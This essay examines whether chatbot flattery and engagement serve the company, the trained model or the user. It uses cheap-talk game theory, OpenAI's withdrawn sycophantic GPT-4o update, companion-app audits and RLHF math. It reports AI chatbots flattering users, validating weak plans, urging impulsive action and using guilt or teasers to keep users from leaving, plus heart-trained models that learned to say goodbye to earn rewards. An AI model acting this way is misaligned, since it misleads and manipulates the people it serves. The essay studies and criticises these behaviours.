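# Whose Interest Does Chatbot Engagement Serve: the Company's, the Model's or the User's?

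## What a concealed sender interest is, and three answers to whose it is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and hold conversations in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Its maker then trains it further to act as an assistant. People ask chatbots for advice as well as facts, and the chatbot often agrees with the person asking, praises what she has made and ends by offering to do more. Sometimes that is what she needs, but when it does her no good, it is reasonable to ask whether the answer served the company's interest, the model's or her own.

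In an invented case, a woman pastes a business plan into a chatbot close to midnight. She wants to leave her job and sell monthly subscription boxes of regional snacks. The plan is weak because it assumes that one in five visitors to her website will subscribe and leaves out the cost of delivery. The chatbot replies that the idea is distinctive and well thought through, doesn't mention the missing delivery cost, and offers to draft the investor pitch right away, which she accepts.

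One explanation is that the interest is the company's. The company earns money from subscriptions or advertising and does better when people come back, so it has a reason to build a product whose answers make people want to send another message. On this account, the offer to draft the pitch works much like a streaming service autoplaying the next episode.

It is also possible that nobody at the company wanted this reply or gains from it. Training may have rewarded answers that people liked, and because people like praise, the model developed a disposition, or stable tendency, to praise. Calling this the model's "interest" stretches the word, since a tendency need not involve wanting anything. But it can bias replies in a consistent direction, as a commission can bias a salesman's advice.

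Or the user got what she wanted. She had just finished the plan, it was late, and she was looking for encouragement and a pitch. She might have closed the window if the chatbot had opened with delivery costs. But this was her momentary wish, and her reflective preference, what she would endorse later once she had seen the costs, may be quite different.

All of these explanations fit the reply, and its text alone can't show which is right. They share the suspicion of a concealed sender interest: the party that produces a message (the sender) has a stake in how the party that acts on it (the receiver) responds, that stake shapes the message, and the receiver doesn't know about it. Each part of this definition can fail separately. A company may profit from return visits without that interest having shaped this particular reply. A shop assistant's commission may shape the whole sales pitch, but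 it isn't concealed if the customer knows about it. The user's own wish is harder to classify because no second party has a stake, but something may still be hidden from her, since she may take the praise as a judgment of the plan when it reflects her mood.

### The Crawford–Sobel model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) models advice from an interested party, and a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the simplest version. The state of the world is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the sender sees t. The sender sends a message, and the receiver reads it and picks an action y. The receiver loses (y − t)², so her ideal action is t. The sender loses (y − t − b)², so the sender's ideal action is t + b, where b is a fixed positive number called the bias. Economists call this setting cheap talk because the message does not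 directly change either loss and nobody can check it.

In the business-plan case, t is how good the plan is and y is how heavily the woman commits to it. She and the sender agree that a better plan deserves a larger commitment. They differ only over how large it should be, and the sender always wants it to be a little larger than she would want if she knew t.

Full honesty cannot last in this game. If she believed every number she heard, a sender with a bias of 0.05 who saw a plan worth 0.50 would report 0.55. She knows the bias, so she would expect this and stop taking the numbers at face value. At the opposite extreme, which economists call babbling, the sender says the same thing whatever the plan, and she ignores it. This outcome is always stable because neither can gain by changing course.

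Sobel and Crawford proved that in every equilibrium (every pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing), the sender divides the range of states into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the state lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the existence proof and supplied a correct one; the theorem stands. Coarse messages can be credible where precise ones can't because they force the sender to exaggerate by a large step. A sender restricted to "poor", "middling" and "good" cannot nudge the receiver up by 0.05. The sender can lie only by jumping a whole category, which for most states overshoots even what the sender wants.

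The lengths of the intervals follow from the sender's indifference at each cut. If a cut c separates a lower interval of length L from an upper one of length R, a receiver who hears an interval acts on its midpoint, so the two possible actions are c − L/2 and c + R/2. A sender who sees exactly c must be indifferent between them, so the sender's ideal, c + b, must lie halfway between them, at c + (R − L)/4. This gives R = L + 4b, so each interval is longer by 4b than the one below it. If N such intervals are to fill the whole range, the first must have length (1 − 2N(N − 1)b)/N, which is positive only when 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. This inequality sets the maximum number of distinguishable messages for a given bias.

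With b = 0.05, three messages give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which passes. Four give 1.2, which fails. The best that the two parties can manage is this:

| Message | States it covers | Length | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Poor" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Middling" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| "Good" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

"Good" covers more than half of all plans. When an adviser is known to lean toward high ratings, praise is less precise than criticism.

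Two messages are possible only if 4b is below 1, so once b reaches 0.25, only babbling is left. A receiver who knows the bias then learns nothing from anything the sender says. This happens even though the conflict is only a quarter of the scale and both sides still agree that better plans deserve more.

The sender does not gain from this. A receiver who knows the bias always acts on her best estimate, so her average action equals the average state, whatever the sender would prefer. With a bias of b = 0.05, her expected loss is about 0.016, against 0.083 under babbling. The sender's loss is hers plus b². Both would be better off if the sender could promise to be precise.

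### A bias she knows and a bias she does not

Everything so far assumes that the receiver knows b, as the MIT lecturer tells the class in reply to a student's question. Exaggerating gains the sender nothing when the receiver knows b, but a receiver who suspects nothing hears t + b, acts on it, and gives the sender the ideal outcome every time.

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, ran the game with eight language models as senders. Each prompt gave the model the state, the bias and the payoff rule, and asked for a single message. Without a hint about intervals, the models reported the state plus the bias, with no blurring. At b = 0.01, about 99.5% of the reports fell within 0.002 of t + b. Telling the models to maximise the sender's payoff rather than be honest made almost no difference. The receiver, a statistical decoder fitted to hundreds of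 messages paired with their true states, subtracted the offset and recovered the state. So a constant, known bias does a calibrated receiver no harm. But the woman with the snack boxes has only one reply about one plan to learn from, and she will find out its true t from her bank balance a year later, if at all.

People do discount known motives, but unevenly. Stock analysts tend to rate stocks too favorably, especially when they have ties to the bank underwriting the stock. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, used New York Stock Exchange trading data to see which investors allowed for this. Large institutional traders did, showing no unusual reaction to "buy" recommendations and selling on "hold". Small individual traders took the same recommendations literally. They bought on "buy", did nothing on "hold", drew no distinction between analysts with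 and without ties, and lost money as a result.

A trusting receiver can do better than a suspicious one. If she takes t + b at face value, she loses b², which is 0.0025 when b = 0.05. That is well under the 0.016 she loses in the three-message equilibrium, where suspicion makes communication less precise. In this model, plain trust becomes worse than ignoring the sender altogether only when the bias reaches about 0.3. But the trusting receiver's errors all favor the sender, and because she does not know that a bias exists, she cannot notice when it grows or correct for it.

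Telling her about the bias does not always help either. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, point out that once a receiver adjusts for a bias, the expert has a reason to exaggerate further, so communication may not improve. They also find that if the advice covers several qualities and everyone knows what the expert wants, the expert can credibly praise one quality at the expense of another. A reply that called the snacks appealing but the costings hopeless could give her information that praise for both could not.

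If the chatbot's warmth is a fixed habit, a user who learns its size can subtract it and recover the information, as the decoder did. If a company keeps adjusting the product to how users respond, it can adjust to her discount too.

### Epistemic vigilance

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) claims that humans have a suite of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. On its account, a reliable informant must be competent, meaning they have the information, and benevolent, meaning they intend to share it. Interests are a bigger worry than competence, because other people are wrong about as often as we are, but their interests overlap with ours and rarely match them exactly.

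Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd, where we can trust strangers not to collide with us because everyone is watching everyone else a little, mostly without noticing. Even three-year-olds prefer informants who are kind and who have been right before, and by four children expect a dishonest informant to say false things. Vigilance can also be specific, as when we trust a friend's judgment of prints in general but trust it less when she is selling the print.

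That last kind of check matters most here because the others are weak. Sperber and colleagues review a large literature which finds that people, including trained observers, are poor at spotting lies from a speaker's manner. People can still ask what the speaker stands to gain. The paper concerns talk between humans, so applying it to chatbots is an inference, though it looks like a fairly safe one. A fluent, well-informed reply has every sign of competence but almost no sign of motive, such as a commission, a print for sale, or a friend's bad experience with the same adviser last year. The woman probably knows in a general way that the company would like to keep her as a customer. She does not know whether, or how much, that wish affected the sentence about her plan, so she cannot tell how much to discount it.

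Laboratory research on lying offers only limited help when the sender's interest is concealed. *When Less is More* (Vieira and Fontanari, 2025) notes that experiments typically show all participants the payoffs, whereas outside the laboratory an intent to mislead is often hidden.

### Who the sender is when a chatbot answers

In Crawford and Sobel's paper, a single sender sees the state, has the bias and writes the message. With a chatbot, these roles are divided. The company decides what the product is for and what to reward. Training turns those decisions into a model, with side effects that nobody chose. Users' ratings then influence further training. The model alone writes the reply, but people who never saw the user's business plan chose the goals.

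The main technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer starts with a model that already gives passable answers and adjusts it to give answers that people are predicted to rate highly. Training uses far more answers than people could read, so the developer first collects human judgments, often choices between two answers to the same question, and trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model scores each new answer, and training shifts the chatbot's model toward answers that score well. If the judges tended to prefer answers that complimented them, the reward model will score such answers higher and the chatbot will learn to flatter users without anyone instructing it to.

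Ratings from ordinary users can enter the same process. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) describes how the company starts with its Model Spec, a written set of principles, and teaches its models to apply them partly with thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on ChatGPT's answers. One decent reason for using these clicks is that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI put it in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*.

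Before releasing a new version, a company can also run an A/B test, in which it gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of the product and compares what they do. Because the groups are random, a difference in behaviour between large groups is good evidence that the version caused it. The test doesn't measure whether the behaviour was good for anyone, and the company chooses which behaviour to count.

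Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user beyond what the facts or good judgment support. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) listed validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the faults of a GPT-4o update that the company had withdrawn in April 2025. Offering to write the investor pitch at midnight, before anyone has mentioned delivery costs, is arguably a way of urging impulsive action.

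The same question arises on a smaller scale with human advisers. Malmendier and Shanthikumar sort the explanations for analysts' favorable recommendations into strategic ones, such as pleasing company management and winning business for the bank, and nonstrategic ones, in which the analysts are sincerely too optimistic. An investor who reads "buy" can't tell which explanation applies, but she doesn't need to know in order to discount the recommendation. A regulator would need to know, because changing how analysts are paid does little to correct sincere optimism. Chatbots add a further complication, since the incentive may belong to a firm and the optimism to a trained network.

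### Approval of one answer and engagement over weeks

Approval and engagement are easy to confuse. Approval is a favourable verdict on a single answer, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. Engagement is how much and how often people use the product, which companies measure by time spent, messages sent or return visits. Companies often summarise return visits as retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Approval is convenient for training because it is available within seconds and applies to a particular piece of text, whereas one-month retention takes a month to measure and is hard to attribute to any one sentence.

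OpenAI made a related distinction when it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Satisfaction also differs from engagement, since people can spend more and more hours on a product even as they come to like it less.

In the business-plan case, the quantities could easily move in opposite directions. The woman clicks thumbs-up at midnight and accepts the chatbot's offer of a pitch, which adds approval and a few more messages. In March, after spending her savings on snack boxes, she remembers that the chatbot told her the plan was well thought through, and she cancels her subscription. If the chatbot had asked about delivery instead, she might have given it a thumbs-down and gone to bed annoyed, but then kept using it for years because it had been right. A company that cared only about return visits would have wanted the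 blunter reply for this customer.

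## The company's interest: return visits, growth and revenue

By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, and that month the company used it to help choose between versions of the chatbot. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, recalled that some colleagues couldn't see why it would matter whether people used it.

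### The update called HH

That month engineers were preparing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. They built many candidate versions, each trained in a slightly different way, and gave the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety to some users in an A/B test. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

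Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what the company calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it comes across. The team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday, April 25. Users complained at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day.

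OpenAI rolled back only as far as GG, its version from late March, even though GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had complained were too sycophantic. GG was better at maths, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those improvements.

OpenAI traced the flattery to training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked, which may well have been an accident. The commercial argument is about the company's later decision to pick this version from several candidates.

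Picking by return rate can favour flattery even if nobody at the company wants it. Suppose that usefulness and flattery vary independently among the candidates and that both bring people back. The candidate with the highest return rate will then tend to be above average on both. If each quality accounts for half of the variation in return rates, about half of the winner's lead comes from flattery. Screening the candidates for intelligence first increases that share, because the remaining candidates are similar in ability and differ mainly in manner. If the screening halves the spread in usefulness (its standard deviation), flattery accounts for about four-fifths of the winner's lead. OpenAI also screened for intelligence before picking HH by return rate, but nobody outside the company knows the real proportions.

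### Two accounts of the warning

Accounts differ on how clearly OpenAI staff had identified the problem before launch. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. In its post-mortem of May 2, 2025, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. It said that some expert testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and that some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. It also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

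Both accounts could be literally true. Concerns raised in a Slack channel may not have appeared in test reports, and a tester who disliked the gushing may have recorded it as a matter of style. But in the company's version, good numbers outweighed a vague unease, whereas in the employees' version, a team had named the fault, which OpenAI's own Model Spec discourages, and the company still went by the numbers. Neither side is disinterested. Many of the employees spoke anonymously about decisions they may have opposed, and the company was explaining an embarrassing mistake a week after making it. The employees' version seems somewhat more likely, given the earlier discussions that OpenAI admits to.

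The points of agreement matter more for the commercial explanation. OpenAI says that it had to decide whether subjective doubts justified holding back an update with good A/B results, and that it launched because of positive signals from the users who had tried it. According to its post-mortem, its A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and users seemed to like the model. The employees add that people came back more often. If OpenAI had based its decision on clicks alone, it would have been relying on users' own judgments of the model. Daily return is more closely tied to revenue, but the public record doesn't show how much it influenced the decision.

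OpenAI's launch checks did not include a sycophancy test at the time, though its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems, even when the A/B test results look good.

### From Code Orange to revenue

GPT-4o's warmth had been valuable to OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 (reposted by Low, 2025) that the company's reliance on user feedback had significantly boosted daily active users. One person who had worked on the model described the rise as a "wow" bump rather than a small, statistically significant one.

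In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its default model, GPT-4o, with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some people found it cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four of them, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

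OpenAI could meet a 5% growth goal through faster answers or better search rather than praise. But the message mentioned the growth target alongside the safer chatbot's failure to connect, which is about the closest the public evidence comes to linking warmth to a commercial goal. Around the same time, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again, with a choice of personalities. Fortune (2025) reported that in December Altman declared a "code red", delaying other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

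ChatGPT missed its goal of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). It passed that mark in 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by November. Kantrowitz's *OpenAI* quotes the product lead Adam Fry as saying the company was "staying very focused on how fast ChatGPT is growing".

On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue", meaning that a dollar counts for less the later it arrives. Weekly users were among the "proxy metrics" that need a second step before they turn into revenue, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*. In Brockman's example, reported in Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*, OpenAI should favour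 a region where spending would bring more expected revenue over one where the same spending would bring more weekly users. The company still plans to add users, but it wants to list its shares in 2027, and its annualised revenue had stalled at about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report.

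In late 2026, OpenAI still has a commercial interest in people using its chatbot, but that interest now depends more openly on which conversations make money. Its chief aim is not to have as many people as possible chatting as often as possible.

### What each way of charging rewards

Suppose the woman with the snack boxes pays $20 a month for unlimited messages. Each message uses computing time that the company pays for and brings in no extra revenue, so the company loses a little money when she accepts the investor pitch at midnight. It needs her to renew. If she has a 95% chance of renewing each month, she will make 20 payments on average, or $400. Raising that chance by one percentage point, to 96%, brings the average to 25 payments, or $500. The extra $100 covers the cost of a great many messages. Under this plan, the most profitable customer likes the product enough to keep renewing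 but seldom uses it.

In practice, people who are fond of a chatbot also tend to use it more. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes systems moving "from novelty to habit" as usage becomes deeper and more persistent. Friar says this usage is predictable, which strengthens the platform's economics.

The value of a higher renewal rate also depends on how far ahead the company looks. If it counts only the first six months of payments, raising the rate from 95% to 96% adds less than $3 instead of $100. The blunt reply about delivery costs raises revenue only through years of renewals, so a short horizon removes much of the reason to give it. In his memo, Brockman told staff to plan around six months rather than two years. That was guidance about projects, not a formula for valuing customers, but discounting future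 revenue also makes later renewals count for less.

Subscription revenue also depends partly on use, because paid plans have usage limits. Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* reports that subscribers reached their limits on the GPT-6.2 Astra model 40% faster after OpenAI corrected a billing error in November 2026, and that heavy users could buy extra credits or move to a more expensive plan. Extra messages cost the company money until a subscriber reaches the limit, after which the company can charge for them.

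OpenAI charges software developers by usage for access to its models, so long answers and unnecessary follow-ups earn it more than short, final ones. But the paying customer is often a business that watches its bills, and a developer who finds the model wordy can switch to another supplier. Flattering users helps OpenAI only if they then use the model more. Pay-per-use pricing is therefore probably a poor explanation for flattery, though a decent one for padded answers.

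Advertisers pay for attention, so each extra message from a user who pays nothing gives the company another chance to show an ad, and most users are in that group. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers among its 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one in twelve, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*, a Russian report that cites Bloomberg.

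OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in early 2026. By the end of August, less than 200 days after launch, they were earning revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that by October 21 the ads were running in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Ads appear only on the Free plan and the low-priced Go plan. Friar said in December that the annual rate had reached $3 billion, but this figure was extrapolated from a single day, Cyber Monday, and Friar warned against overselling it. The rate had reached $2 billion less than a month earlier. Even $3 billion would be only about 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue. The companion apps PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, already carried ads in 2025.

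OpenAI says that it labels its ads, that they don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that it has controls to keep them away from sensitive conversations, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. If this is true, the woman needn't worry that praise for her snack boxes comes from a packaging supplier. But separating ads from answers only limits advertisers' influence over what ChatGPT says. OpenAI still benefits from keeping her in the conversation, which is the older problem with advertising. The separation may also weaken. OpenAI has begun testing agents sponsored by businesses and is exploring "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026).

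But advertising can't explain HH, which came out months before ChatGPT carried any ads. If money shaped the decision to release it, it did so through subscriptions and growth, which mattered to a company that needed billions of dollars from investors.

### Companies that optimised retention directly

OpenAI treated the return rate as one consideration among several. Chai Research, which runs a platform of chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, made it the goal and published the results. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with a small language model that they had trained further on novels. They then trained a reward model on what users did instead of on paid judges' opinions. At each turn, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the user saw the one that the reward model scored highest.

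They compared three targets. One reward model predicted whether the user would keep talking. Another predicted whether the user would leave the reply alone instead of pressing the button for a new one, and a third predicted both. Each went to its own group of new users for thirty days, and a further group got the chatbot with no reward model. The figures show the change relative to that last group:

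| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The target that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring people back a month later, though the retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points either way. The reason isn't obvious, since requests for a new reply fell by about 8% in all three groups. The result suggests that longer conversations don't necessarily mean more loyal users, and it gives some support to companies that say they would rather track return visits than time spent.

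Chai's researchers also trained a reward model to predict which messages users would give four stars, the top score. Users gave that score to 84% of the messages they rated, and using the model barely changed conversation length (+1.2%, with a margin of 2.5). Ratings were less useful to the company than users' next actions for learning how to keep them engaged. In a later paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), Chai's researchers conceded that retention might not align perfectly with what they really cared about, and they adopted time spent as their measure.

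Chai's experiments concern the middle of a conversation, while *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when the user says goodbye. The researchers tested six companion apps with 200 conversations each. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to play the user. It exchanged four messages with the companion and then sent a goodbye message, and two of the researchers classified the reply. They counted the reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty for leaving, offered something to entice the user to stay, or ignored the goodbye.

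Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rates were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

To test whether such replies keep people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for fifteen minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. After the polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for another 16 seconds. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four lines raised both figures by smaller amounts. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" line, and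 anger explained some of the extra messages after all five lines. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative line, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving.

In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. A neutral farewell scored 46, a companion that grabbed the user by the arm scored 74, and one that begged the user not to leave scored 70. The "one more thing" line, which was the most effective, scored 43, not statistically different from the neutral farewell. These ratings measured intentions about an invented app, not actual cancellations, but they suggest that clumsy manipulation is much more likely to lose a company customers than subtle manipulation.

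The audit is weaker evidence of a company's motive than it first appears, because it records the replies and not anyone's reasons for them. Users create popular characters on some of these apps, and they may like clingy companions. Flourish had no premium add-ons to sell, but it is only one app, and its purpose also differs from the others'. If revenue pressure alone produced clingy goodbyes, Chai, the company that has published experiments in maximising retention, should have had one of the highest rates of them, but it had the lowest of the five commercial apps.

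ChatGPT's offer to draft an investor pitch is also milder than Jessie's unfinished sentence, which works by withholding what the user will get for staying, because the woman already knows what ChatGPT is offering her.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's answer to the charge is that it has no conflict of interest to conceal. In the terms of the Crawford–Sobel model, it claims a bias close to zero. In OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published in August 2025, three months after it withdrew HH, the company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It does track whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. "Our goals are aligned with yours," it told users, arguing that people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe long term and that less time in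 the product is often a sign that it worked. On the same day, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

There is good support for the argument that maximizing engagement harms a company in the long run. With a flat subscription, the company saves money when a problem takes two messages instead of twenty. Flattery damaged OpenAI's reputation within days. OpenAI then shipped GPT-5, a less validating model, and found that it connected with users less well. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o altogether, which shows that it was not pursuing return visits above all else. Insiders had regarded GPT-4o as a growth engine, and more than 20,000 people had signed petitions to keep it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. But officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

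The full record is less flattering to OpenAI. It first tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025, but quickly restored access for paying subscribers after an outcry. When GPT-5 proved less popular, OpenAI declared a "Code Orange." By the time it retired GPT-4o for good, only 0.1% of users were choosing the model each day, so OpenAI was giving up little business, and lawsuits had made the model more expensive to keep.

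Reputation is also an uneven safeguard. People noticed when HH praised a soggy cereal cafe, but GG, which flattered less blatantly, went back into service for hundreds of millions of users. A company that relies on complaints to correct its product will tend to leave in the flattery that users don't notice, which may be much more than is good for them.

When Altman explained why OpenAI put off its stock market listing in 2026, he said the company needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*). He was talking about AI safety in general, not flattery. But OpenAI would need less protection from its shareholders if its goals were always aligned with its users' goals.

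### Usefulness or attachment

OpenAI's defence depends on return visits being a sign of usefulness. But people return to slot machines as well as to good dentists, and a chart of daily active users doesn't show which kind of return a chatbot is getting.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Yet prerelease versions with a lot of this training showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning, according to the Journal article as excerpted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. If people came back in much larger numbers to a model that was little better at science and reasoning, something else was drawing them. That could have been flattery, but it could also have been clearer explanations or better-worded emails, which are good reasons to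 return and which tests of science don't measure.

Some users certainly came back because they were attached to the model. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, one user wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that other models merely said "I love you" and that only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Fortune reported that about 100,000 people still used the model every day. That is far too few to explain a "wow" bump among all ChatGPT users, but it understates how many had grown attached, because by then only paying subscribers could choose the model. Attachment and usefulness can also overlap. One man told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide.

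A company can't take rising use among its heaviest users as evidence that they are doing well. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that the use harmed them, because lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more.

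People may also come back because they have nowhere else to go. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them over six months with diaries and exit interviews. Many had started with work or school tasks and gradually began confiding in the chatbot. They said it helped to have a patient listener when no therapist was available, but they also worried about dependence and one-sided validation. Most kept using chatbots because therapy cost too much or they didn't want to burden their friends. One participant wished for a person to talk to and didn't have one. A company's count of daily visits doesn't distinguish that participant from someone who came back because yesterday's answer was right.

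## The model's interest: a disposition acquired in training

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that versions of Meta's chatbot trained to earn heart reactions learned to say goodbye too soon. Users can attach a heart to a chatbot message, though they do so for only about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would earn hearts. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version.

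| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score before launch | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The heart-trained versions of the model learned this pattern. In reply to one greeting, a heart-trained version said it had been nice chatting. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts kept saying goodbye to someone who was typing gibberish. Both versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

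Commercial interest doesn't easily explain the early goodbyes. A company that wants long conversations has no use for a chatbot that ends them, and the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited tried to prolong conversations. The early goodbyes didn't help users who had just started talking, either.

The argument that the interest belongs to the trained model rests on results like this one. When a developer rewards approval, training reinforces whatever earns it, and the model acquires a steady bias that the developer did not ask for and may not want. The bias is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it affects conversations whether or not anyone profits from them. A charity that trained a free chatbot on the same ratings would get the same bias.

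### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on ratings makes a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. They start from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to raise the average reward without moving too far from the model as it was before, known as the base model. A number β (beta) sets how hard training pushes, with a higher β allowing a larger departure. If training achieved this aim perfectly, the new probability of each answer to a given prompt would be:

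new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In this idealised picture, training makes high-scoring answers more common and low-scoring ones rarer, but it adds no answers that the base model couldn't already have given.

Now divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user's false belief and those that correct it. Let p be the share that agree before training. Let A be the average of exp(β × reward) over the agreeing answers and C the same average over the correcting ones. After training, the share of agreeing answers is:

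p × A ÷ (p × A + (1 − p) × C)

This is larger than p exactly when A is larger than C. So agreement with false beliefs becomes more common when agreeing answers have a higher exponential reward weight than corrections, and less common when they have a lower one.

The woman with the snack boxes believes that one in five visitors to her website will subscribe. Suppose the base model agrees with her in 40% of its replies and corrects her in the other 60%, and that agreeing always earns 0.5 more reward than correcting. At β = 1, each agreeing reply gains a relative weight of exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The agreeing share becomes 0.4 × 1.65 ÷ (0.4 × 1.65 + 0.6), or about 52%. At β = 4, the relative weight is exp(2), or about 7.39, and the share rises to about 83%. The last column of the table shows the results for a base model that agrees only 1% of the time.

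| β | Relative weight of agreeing replies | Starting from 40% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40% | 1% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 52% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 83% | 6.9% |

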